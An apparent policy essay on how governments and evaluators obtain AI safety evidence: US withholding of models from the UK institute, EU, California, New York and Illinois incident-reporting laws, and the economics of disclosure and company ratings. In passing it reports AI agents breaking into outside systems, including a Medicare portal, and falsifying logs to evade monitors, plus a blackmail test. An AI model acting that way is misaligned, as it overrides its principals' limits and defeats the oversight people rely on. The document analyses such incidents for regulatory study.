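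On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays the Politico story. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Business Standard published Bloomberg's account as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

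A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable because a model that is very good at finding security flaws gives its first users a head start, which the US might want to use for repairs. But developers often leave little time for testing before a launch, so AISI may get none if it has to wait for American officials to finish.

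The official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. American officials may have tested Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI, and the companies had to comply or risk its displeasure, according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic had particular reason to take the request seriously because the government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest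 models to any foreign national.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but had no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with the reversal.

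The UK and US institutes' existing agreement did not protect AISI from the September request, which came from a White House office with more power than either institute. In April 2024 the institutes had agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. Later that year they ran joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. They were still working together in July 2026, when they published on Kimi K3.

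AISI's access to American models therefore depends on the developer agreeing to it and the US government tolerating it. The developer's consent is visible in the agreements that AISI announces, but the need for the government's tolerance became visible only when Washington withdrew it. Other countries also have a stake in this access, because AISI has agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and cannot share findings about a model it never received.

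The US could have sent the UK its own test results instead of the models. This would have kept the models in the US and still warned an ally about serious dangers, but AISI would have had to rely on tests it could not repeat, much as METR's readers rely on evidence they cannot see. Publication would have suffered whether or not the US shared its results. The US centre had stopped issuing reports in June, so if AISI had no access to a model, neither institute could tell the public about it before release.

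### Withheld by a developer, or unused by a government

When a government tester is not given a model, the remedy depends on who decided to withhold it, as the case of Mythos 5.1 shows. If Anthropic had refused on its own initiative, the UK could have tried to persuade it or passed a law requiring it to cooperate. If Anthropic was following an American request, pressure on the company would have achieved little, and diplomats would have had to address the problem. De Zoete's letter to Parliament reported that the company had not shared the model, but members could not have learned from that fact alone who made the decision.

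A different failure occurs when a developer shares its model but the government makes poor use of what it learns. The clearest example is the US centre's role in 2026, as described by Transformer. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre's director was reportedly briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet the test results appear to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

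The government acted quite forcefully, but it lacked a dependable way to get the technical evidence to the people making the decision. Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. That would still have been true if Anthropic had shared more.

Security agencies may be using the US centre's unpublished findings to protect government networks, and they might have good reason to keep quiet about it. But the public cannot tell whether the agencies are using the findings or no one has read them. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

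The British response to AISI's December tests better illustrates what a government can do with such information. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks could be vulnerable. It advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

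That advice was useful even though AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It reached people who could protect themselves, and it did not require OpenAI to publish anything about how the model works. AISI also has closer links to the rest of government than its American counterpart does. For example, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

A law requiring developers to share information would help when they refuse, and would make a government's access depend less on their goodwill. It would not by itself make officials read what they receive, act on it or tell the public.

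## Confidential reports that the law requires

The law in the European Union and California already requires developers to send reports, and the law in New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Developers can still refuse to take part in document reviews, embedded assessments and government testing. Most of what the required reports contain stays confidential, so officials learn much more from them than the public does.

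The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, and it goes in several directions. For example, a developer might brief officials on a capability it has just noticed. The Forum runs one such exchange. Under a March 2025 agreement, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use it only for safety and security. Governments did not take part in the exchange during its first year.

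The Forum wants companies to share near misses through voluntary exchanges, because too many minor reports could obscure the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less in these exchanges if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Both points are plausible, but the arrangement would also suit the Forum's members, who would decide which near misses officials hear about. Lawmakers have taken a middle course by requiring developers to report regularly on risk, even if nothing has gone wrong, as well as to report particular incidents.

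### The European Union

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in detail how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

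A developer that follows the Code sends the Commission's AI Office three kinds of document. The first is a safety and security framework, which explains how the developer assesses and manages risk in general. The second is a model report, due before the developer places a model on the European market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the report covers the risks the developer identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards. The report must also describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build and oversee other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what this description should include about internal deployment. The developer publishes only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

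The third document is the serious-incident report. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what goes into it: a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the root cause and any corrective action. The report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. BCLP gives 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

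Signatories also have to look for incidents, because they can't report incidents they don't know about. The Code requires them to monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the duties cover a model's whole life, including the time before release.

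The Act's coverage of unreleased models is less clear. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of its recitals excludes models that a company uses for purely internal purposes without affecting anyone's rights. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover it, although an attack on another company is hard to describe as a purely internal use.

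Article 78 of the Act protects the information developers hand over. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only the information they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings. The AI Office can therefore tell the public about a danger, but a journalist is unlikely to get the report behind the warning.

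Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each demand must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information requested, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access to it, including its source code. A company that refuses or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

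### The Commission's first demands

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes the Commission's weak position in May 2026. OpenAI had offered it access to the GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had met officials four or five times about Mythos without offering access, and a spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for it.

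The Commission got its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered the safety and security of models, their evaluation by outside experts, and how developers monitor them after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the recipients.

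The companies answered, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission asked because the incident reports the companies had filed, as the law required, did not give it an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

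Her account is the best evidence so far of what compulsory incident reports achieve. The Commission received some reports, which it could not have counted on in May. But each report describes one event that the developer noticed and judged serious, so the Commission still could not say how often agents had escaped. To find out the total, it had to use a second power, which lets it demand answers.

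The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can order developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall a model. By early November it had not announced a formal investigation of either company, though Virkkunen said one was possible.

American officials can demand information from AI developers without an AI law. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, and what it collects this way is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Like the Commission, it can ask about matters that a developer would never have thought to report,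 but only if it already knows enough to ask about them.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

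A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

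California's list of reportable incidents is short. The law does not require a developer to report the theft of model weights until somebody is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. The EU's Code treats the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within 5 days. Only the fourth category in California's law covers a warning sign when no harm has occurred, and whether it applies depends on how much the developer thinks the risk has risen.

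The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note of whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too.

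Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to them to staff who need it.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The clause allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. It does not have to report anything about the summaries, so the public may never learn even in general terms what they contain.

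The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, so the state does not depend entirely on the company's account. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law also does not specifically protect employees who report to independent evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research.

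A large developer that fails to report, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter developers, though the publicity of a lawsuit might. Smaller developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

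### New York and Illinois

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the definitions, but sets a stricter reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe so. This stops a company from delaying the deadline by prolonging its inquiry.

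Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and any schedule for the summaries other than a quarterly one needs its approval. Both are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. The exemption for the summaries cites section 1421 of the Act, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but someone seeking the summaries could try to argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

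New York's final Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the state's SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Illinois is the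 only one of the three states where the public will regularly see an outsider's findings about a named company. However, the auditor checks compliance with the law, and a company can comply while its models remain dangerous.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Illinois law instead puts a duty on the developer.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
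|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
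| Risk from internal use | Part of the model report | Summary every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| What the public sees | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Anonymised annual report on incidents | Anonymised annual report from 2028 | Anonymised report on incidents; redacted audit report |
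| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Federal rules could replace some of these duties. All three states can accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as their own. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report they file with federal authorities. California's law has no such requirement, so its officials might stop receiving reports directly.

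### One incident and four regulators

Suppose a large developer finds, on the morning of 1 February 2027, that one of its agents has broken into a French hospital's network and copied files. The agent was working on an internal coding task and falsified its activity log so that the company's monitors would not notice. The agent runs on a model that the company also sells in Europe. Nobody is hurt. The company has signed the Code, and its staff conclude the same day that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

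The reports would then fall due as follows:

- 4 February: New York's new office, and the emergency management agency and Attorney General of Illinois
- 6 February: the EU's AI Office, if the company treats the intrusion as a serious cybersecurity breach
- 16 February: California's Office of Emergency Services

The AI Office would receive updates every four weeks. If the intrusion had put patients in imminent danger, the company would also have had until 2 February to alert the police or a public safety agency. Neither the California nor the New York law requires the company to tell the hospital.

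The public might hear nothing about the incident for eleven months. In January 2028, California and New York would each be due to produce an annual report that could include the incident without naming the developer. By then the model would probably be obsolete. The hospital, the developer or a journalist could disclose the incident earlier, but none of the three state laws would require the developer to do so.

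A small change in the company's judgement would also change who receives a report. If its staff decided that the agent's deception had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe, no report would be due in California or New York, and probably none in Illinois. The AI Office would still be entitled to one, because a cyberattack counts under the Code whether or not it raises that risk. If the company noticed nothing until the hospital telephoned in April, all the deadlines would run from then.

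### The Australian Medicare portal

No duty to report clearly applied when OpenAI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August, but the Australian government was not told until September.

Of the four laws above, only California's and the EU's were in force. California's would have applied only if the access had injured someone, caused harm on a catastrophic scale, or involved deception that materially raised catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a government portal does not meet any of these conditions by itself. The EU's Code is more likely to apply because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but whether this one was serious enough is debatable. In November the Commission asked which incidents had happened in Europe, which suggests that location also matters to it.

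Even a prompt report under either law would have gone to California or the AI Office rather than to Australia. California's list of bodies with which the state may share an incident report does not include foreign governments. The AI Office could have warned Australia, but nothing in the Act clearly obliges it to. Australia's data-breach law generally requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach. Here that was presumably part of the Australian government, which could not report an intrusion it did not know about.

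OpenAI seems to have had no clear legal duty to tell Australia, and the government may not have heard until about a month after OpenAI found out. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay only if it covered this kind of event and required notice to the victim. It would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI knew. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission would be simpler than the existing laws, because it would not require anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

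### What the developer still decides

The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on a developer's reading of the thresholds. It was the most serious loss of control that the public knew of, yet a company's lawyers could argue either way about whether California's definition covers it. No injuries were reported, and it is unclear whether the agents' falsified records count as subverting the developer's monitoring. The attack also began in an evaluation, though not one designed to provoke deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical in all three states, so more laws on this model would repeat the ambiguity.

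Developers have even more freedom in the quarterly summaries. SB 53 does not specify how long a summary should be, which models it should cover or what evidence it should include. It also does not give the Office of Emergency Services an express power to demand the assessment behind the summary. The office would be in a worse position than METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, because METR could read the whole argument and ask questions about it.

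Three months is also long enough that a model could go into heavy internal use just after one summary and be on public sale before the next. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They propose that developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue in it that this use is safe. The reports would follow one standard format that satisfies California, New York and the EU. Evidence about insider threats would go mainly to regulators, since insiders could exploit it.

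This format would make the summaries more useful and easier to compare, but developers do not have to follow it. A regulator that wanted it would have to require it. New York is best placed to do so. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state's new office can make rules that add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

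### Too few readers and too little to read

Officials also need the time and expertise to use the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The law requires it to review developers' incident reports, but not the internal-use summaries. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which should make it easier to hire specialists. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the EU's AI Office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. The office also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

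The Frontier Model Forum is right that being able to receive a report is different from being able to act on it. It is also concerned about a flood of minor reports, but current American laws are so narrow that the offices may receive very few. Its request for deadlines long enough for proper analysis is stronger in principle, since a developer rarely understands the cause of an incident within 72 hours. However, California and New York at first require only a short statement, which the developer can amend later, and the EU allows for a final report after the incident is over. An early notice that turns out to be partly wrong is still useful to someone who has to protect a network.

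A more serious objection is that companies give minimal answers when the law compels them to report. A company that volunteers information to an evaluator wants to persuade it of something, but one that reports under threat of a penalty has reason to let its lawyers write as little as the law allows. It may also avoid assessments that it would have to summarise. The Commission's experience is consistent with this, since it received the reports it was owed and still lacked an overall picture. But this is weak evidence, because Virkkunen also blamed the companies' ignorance, and nobody outside the Commission can read the reports to check how thorough they were.

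An official can learn from even a minimal report that something happened and when, information Australia lacked for months. Beyond that, the report's value depends on whether the official can require the developer to answer follow-up questions. The Commission can, but California's Office of Emergency Services would have to either persuade the developer to explain or refer the matter to the Attorney General.

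## How a public risk judgement changes what developers share

The law can make a developer send a short report, but developers volunteered most of the detailed evidence that outsiders have received so far, and they could stop. One argument for restraint is that if an outside body publishes an adverse judgement about a model or a company too early, developers will expect the same treatment next time and share less, which lawyers would call a chilling effect. The public could then know less about the risks than if the outside body had waited.

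A public risk judgement could change what developers share afterwards, whether or not it was right. Developers might share less after an accurate judgement that came early, yet keep sharing after a mistaken one.

### What makes a judgement premature

A judgement can be premature because the evidence is incomplete, the developer has not had a chance to reply, or nobody has had time to fix the problem and test the fix. These failings often occur together but do different kinds of damage. Incomplete evidence makes the judgement more likely to be wrong. Without a reply, errors remain that the developer could have corrected quickly. Publishing before a fix can do harm even if the judgement is accurate, because attackers can still use the weakness or because the developer never planned to release the model in that state.

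These problems also take different amounts of time to fix. METR gave four companies a week to comment on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which was enough for a reply. Anthropic fixed one weakness in its monitoring within a day of hearing about it, but changing how a model behaves can require more training. Producing better evidence may take months, or may require a test that doesn't exist yet.

Favourable judgements can be premature too. A statement that a model poses little risk may rest on just as little evidence as early criticism, but the developer has no reason to complain about it. If evaluators hold back only their early criticism, the public record will be skewed towards favourable judgements.

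Waiting for clear evidence of danger may also leave an evaluator little time to warn anyone. In his 2026 notes on third-party risk assessment, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, says he expects current risks to look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. The evaluator could instead judge whether a developer is on track to handle later risks, but that requires much more contentious assumptions about the future.

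Some critics argue that a warning should not require proof of danger. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. If the burden were on the company, an evaluator could say at any time that the company had not shown its model to be safe, which takes much less evidence than showing that the model is dangerous. METR made this kind of criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research.

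### A model of the decision to share

The developer's decision can be written as a simple inequality. It shares its evidence if

*b* − *pc* > −*s*

where:

- *b* is the benefit of sharing, such as useful criticism or greater public trust
- *p* is the probability that an adverse public judgement follows
- *c* is what that judgement would cost the developer, for example in lost customers or new lawsuits
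- *s* is the public cost of staying silent.

The left side is what the developer expects from sharing, and the right side is what it expects from silence, so the developer shares as long as *p* is less than (*b* + *s*)/*c*.

As an invented example, let *b* be 2, *c* be 10 and *s* be 0. Suppose 10% of the cases a developer might share involve a real problem, and the developer does not know in advance which ones. An evaluator who waits for good evidence condemns only those cases, so *p* is 0.10. The expected loss from an adverse judgement is 1, which is less than the benefit of 2, so the developer shares.

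Suppose instead that the evaluator judges early, and still catches every real problem but also condemns 22% of sound cases. The probability of an adverse judgement rises to 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.22), or about 0.30. The developer's expected loss is then about 3, so it stops sharing. With these numbers, the developer would keep sharing as long as the evaluator condemned fewer than about 11% of sound cases.

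A public penalty for silence, *s*, can lead the developer to share again. If *s* is 2, the developer shares, because sharing leaves it about 1 worse off and silence leaves it 2 worse off. However, the developer may be able to avoid the penalty by never running the test. It then has nothing to withhold, and if outsiders accept that excuse, *s* falls back to 0 and the developer neither tests nor shares. It loses whatever it would have learned from the test, but that loss may not be enough to make it run the test.

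Early judgements are also less informative. In the example, only about a third of them concern a model with a real problem. If readers knew this, they might react less strongly, and if that lowered *c* below about 6.7, the developer would share again even with no penalty for silence. Expecting a weaker reaction is optimistic, though, since readers may well remember the accusation and never hear about the error rate.

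The results so far assume that the developer does not know whether its own model is sound, and they change if it does. A developer with a sound model faces no risk of an adverse judgement from a patient evaluator. A hasty evaluator has a 22% chance of giving it one, for an expected loss of 2.2, which is just enough to make the developer stop sharing. A developer that knows its model has a serious problem expects an adverse judgement from either evaluator, so it would share only if staying silent led to a loss of more than 8.

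Premature public judgements can discourage developers from sharing favourable safety evidence, but waiting to judge will not persuade a developer to share evidence it knows is unfavourable. To get that evidence, outsiders need either the legal power to demand it or a public that judges silence very harshly.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI company. The model also treats sharing as all or nothing, but a developer can keep talking to an evaluator while sending it summaries instead of logs. That kind of chilling effect would be much harder to notice than a complete refusal to share.

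### Silence as bad news

A result from economics suggests that developers would share anyway. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods may have to do so, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, again invented. Each can prove its score at no cost, and the public knows it has one. If all five stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 do better by publishing. The public then infers that the remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. The developer with 30 publishes too, because the public would otherwise assume its score was 20. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and the public can work out its score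 anyway.

In the sharing model, staying silent hurts a developer more as more developers share. The model also gives a reason not to withhold judgement when evidence is incomplete, because developers share to avoid the harsh conclusions the public draws from silence. An evaluator that gives silent companies the benefit of the doubt weakens their incentive to share.

AI developers face some public pressure to disclose. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a full safety report, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing model cards. But Anthropic's report also gave journalists an alarming story, because the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in tests. It is hard to say whether that story hurt Anthropic more than the criticism hurt its rivals.

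### Where unravelling fails

The result holds only if disclosure is free, the public knows that the evidence exists, and the developer cannot avoid having it. Later economists studied cases where these conditions fail. The table applies two of these cases to the invented example.

| Condition | Who stays silent | Score the public assumes for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and everyone has evidence | 10 | 10 |
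| Disclosure costs the equivalent of 25 points | 10, 30 and 50 | 30 |
| Each developer has an even chance of having no evidence | 10 and 30, and any developer without evidence | About 41 |

Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied the cost of disclosure. In the example, the developer with 50 would be left with the equivalent of 25 after the cost of disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent and have the public assume 30. The public therefore cannot tell this middling developer from the worst ones. For an AI company, the cost could come from revealing a trade secret that helps a competitor or a detail that helps an attacker. Confidential channels reduce this cost because competitors and attackers do not see the evidence. This is a good theoretical reason to have them, although a developer still has to worry about what the evaluator will publish.

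Ronald Dye (1985) considered what happens if the public does not know whether a company has any evidence. The public cannot treat silence as an admission, because some silent companies have nothing to disclose, and companies with bad results can hide among them. This applies well to the internal use of AI, where outsiders often do not know what evidence exists. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by asking directly, as METR does with its assurance checklist. To hide a bad result, a company would then have to lie or refuse to answer, and either is riskier than not volunteering the result.

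Steven Shavell (1994) examined whether a duty to disclose changes how much information a seller gathers. A seller that must reveal whatever it finds has less reason to look, just as the developer in the sharing model could avoid the consequences of staying silent by never running the test. AI companies have their own reasons to test, since they need to know whether a model works and what could embarrass them after release. But a test that can only reveal a danger has little commercial use, so developers probably have the weakest incentive to run the tests the public would most like to see. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring companies to evaluate their models as well as report on them.

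Unravelling gives reason to doubt that developers can withhold evidence without consequence, but it does not show that they will disclose everything, because none of its three conditions fully holds in AI.

### How to score a silent company

Organisations that rate AI companies have to decide how to score a company that discloses nothing on a subject. Buck says they can either give the company a bad score or make their best guess about what it is doing.

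If a rater scores silent companies by its best guess, any company doing worse than the rater would guess is better off keeping quiet. Giving companies bad scores for silence removes this advantage, but readers can then no longer take the scores at face value, since a low score may reflect poor safety or only poor disclosure. The company can also say that the rater has no idea what is going on. Buck thinks the company's own staff are especially likely to believe this, because they can see private evidence that the rater lacks.

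This happened to AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies on safety. It initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind said this made them consider the site less credible or useful. Their reaction is understandable, since Google could have had excellent security without describing it publicly. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defences, so security is probably the worst area in which to treat a lack of disclosure as a sign of poor practice.

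Buck still thinks raters should perhaps try to persuade their audiences to accept assessments that assume the worst. This would be easier if raters published two figures, one based on what the company has demonstrated and one based on what the rater believes. A company could then score worse for not sharing information without the rater having to claim that the company is dangerous.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, avoids much of the problem by grading documents instead of practices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for the role of internal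 audit. A company whose framework doesn't mention internal auditors may still have them, but it cannot easily dispute the omission.

Because low scores on a demanding scale do not show what a company could realistically achieve, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. This comparison creates useful public pressure because a company cannot credibly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it.

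SaferAI published its reasoning, the passages it relied on and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so companies can contest a score and outsiders can check it. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a better document without changing its practices.

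They argue that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Companies may have a legal reason to weaken them. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and vague promises are harder to break. A vague framework earns a low score from SaferAI, but a company's lawyers might well care more about the fine.

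The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas. Neither it nor SaferAI's rating uses a company's confidential information, so a company cannot retaliate by cutting off access. It can only publish less, which would probably lower its score. The chilling effect is therefore least plausible for ratings of this kind. The public also learns the least from them about unreleased models and internal incidents, which companies rarely describe in the documents that raters use.

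### Rankings and unseen evidence

An evaluator with private access can learn about internal models and incidents, but readers may have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for cases where a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state, such as when an evaluator uses private facts to say only that things look fine. He does not mean the term negatively and says he will probably change it. It does not cover a report that discloses a private fact, even if readers cannot check that fact.

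An adverse judgement can do a developer more harm when it rests on evidence the public cannot see. If SaferAI makes a mistake, the company can point to the relevant passage in its published framework. If an evaluator misreads an internal log, the company may have to publish the log to prove it, revealing what the confidential channel was meant to protect. Letting the developer reply before publication is therefore more important when the evidence is private. Secrecy also helps the developer when the judgement is favourable, because critics cannot check the evidence.

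Comparisons between companies give developers more to lose by sharing private evidence. For that reason, Buck thinks they are probably a bad idea if the aim is to use that evidence to tell people about the overall level of risk, though he thinks they make sense if the aim is to pressure companies to behave better. METR avoided such comparisons in its four-company assessment.

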